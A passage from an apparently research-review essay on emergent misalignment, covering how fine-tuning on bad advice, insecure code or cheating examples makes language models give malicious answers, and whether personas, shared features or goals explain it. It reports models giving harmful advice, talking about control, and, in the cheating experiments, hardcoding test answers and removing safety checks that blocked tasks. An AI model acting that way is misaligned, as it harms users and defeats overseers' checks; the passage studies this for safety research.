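They then fine-tuned three models on these documents, lightly edited and presented as answers to questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a run where about a third of answers were incoherent. When the models were instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. When the same model was trained on new questions and answers based on random documents, the rate was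 4.0 per cent. The documents' theme therefore made a difference, but mainly when the text also had the form of an assistant answering a question. This fits Kim and colleagues' results on answer formats.

It isn't clear whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style was responsible. Zhang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human answers to chemistry questions on Stack Overflow, and the most downvoted answers caused more of it than the most upvoted. This suggests a machine-written style isn't essential. However, when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, misalignment appeared mostly alongside incoherence, so human-written text may have a different effect.

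### Similarity that was there before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning largely predict it. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's cosine distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, they scored the model's answers for evil.

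Prompts closer to the training data produced more evil answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were was −0.73. For the original models' answers it was −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just due to some questions tending to get more evil answers.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the noise. If single prompts had a correlation of −0.3, averages of 20 would have one of about −0.8. They also report the best layer for each model, but the same relationship appears at many other depths, so prior similarity doesn't seem to be confined to a narrow band of layers.

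The form of the training data also mattered. Misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues kept the content but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice. It fell even when insecure code became advice, so the advice format isn't always more harmful.

Zhang and colleagues found a sharper contrast between depths. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation before fine-tuning lay in the 128 main directions of the training prompts:

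$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert\hat a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the test prompt's activation minus the average training activation, and $\hat a$ is the part of $a$ that lies in the training prompts' main directions. An overlap of 1 means that $a$ lies entirely in those directions. They then checked whether overlap predicted how similarly fine-tuning changed the activations of the test prompt and the training prompts.

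In 64-layer Qwen models, overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation at layer 32 and 26 per cent at layer 64. With random directions instead, it explained less than 5 per cent at either layer. The difference between the layers may mean that the middle of the network generalises and the top doesn't. However, Zhang and colleagues compared only those two layers, and layer 64 is the last one, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the upper third. The difference also shrank, to 25 per cent at layer 32 against 18 per cent at layer 64, when they averaged activations over the whole prompt instead of using its last token.

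Here, overlap predicts how activations move, which isn't the same as predicting misalignment. In a separate analysis, activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in the models' later alignment scores, leaving at least half to be explained by the training data and other factors.

Similarity explains which questions are affected better than it explains why the answers turn malicious. A model trained on bad car advice might instead have become careless about everything, or ignorant. Explaining the bank robbery answer seems to require knowing something about what the model had already associated with bad advice.

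### A persona, a goal or shared features?

Wang and colleagues think this association is a persona. During pretraining, a model learns to predict many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening such a character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Some of their reasoning models wrote of having a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code.

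However, there is good evidence against a single evil persona. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. Wang and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

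Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation more firmly. They compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The average correlation between evil and distance from the training data was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models, but only −0.08 in the prompted ones. The results varied a lot between models, though, and in Olmo the two correlations were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66. A persona could also explain why misalignment fades with distance, if fine-tuning taught the model to adopt a bad character in situations like those in its training data.

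Shared features explain the results with fewer assumptions. Sarcasm, villains' speech and reckless advice may overlap in a model's activations, so training on one may strengthen the others, by an amount that depends on the model and the data. Some of these features represent characters and can reasonably be called "personas". But Wang and colleagues also found features for understatement and scathing reviews, which are closer to tones of voice than to characters with aims.

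The evidence for a generalised goal is much weaker. Most of the tests use single answers to prompts such as "I feel bored", which give a model little opportunity to pursue a goal. Wang and colleagues also reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. This quick reversal is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning strengthened existing features than if it created a lasting goal, although further training could also hide a goal without removing it.

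Their experiments on cheating come closest to showing that a model acquired a goal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests, such as skipping the tests or hardcoding the answers. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, but it became more likely to remove safety checks that blocked a task. It could have acquired the goal of completing tasks by any means, or learned a habit of taking shortcuts from the examples. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions, so even a middle-layer feature that reliably marks misalignment can't show whether the model has adopted a character or acquired a goal.
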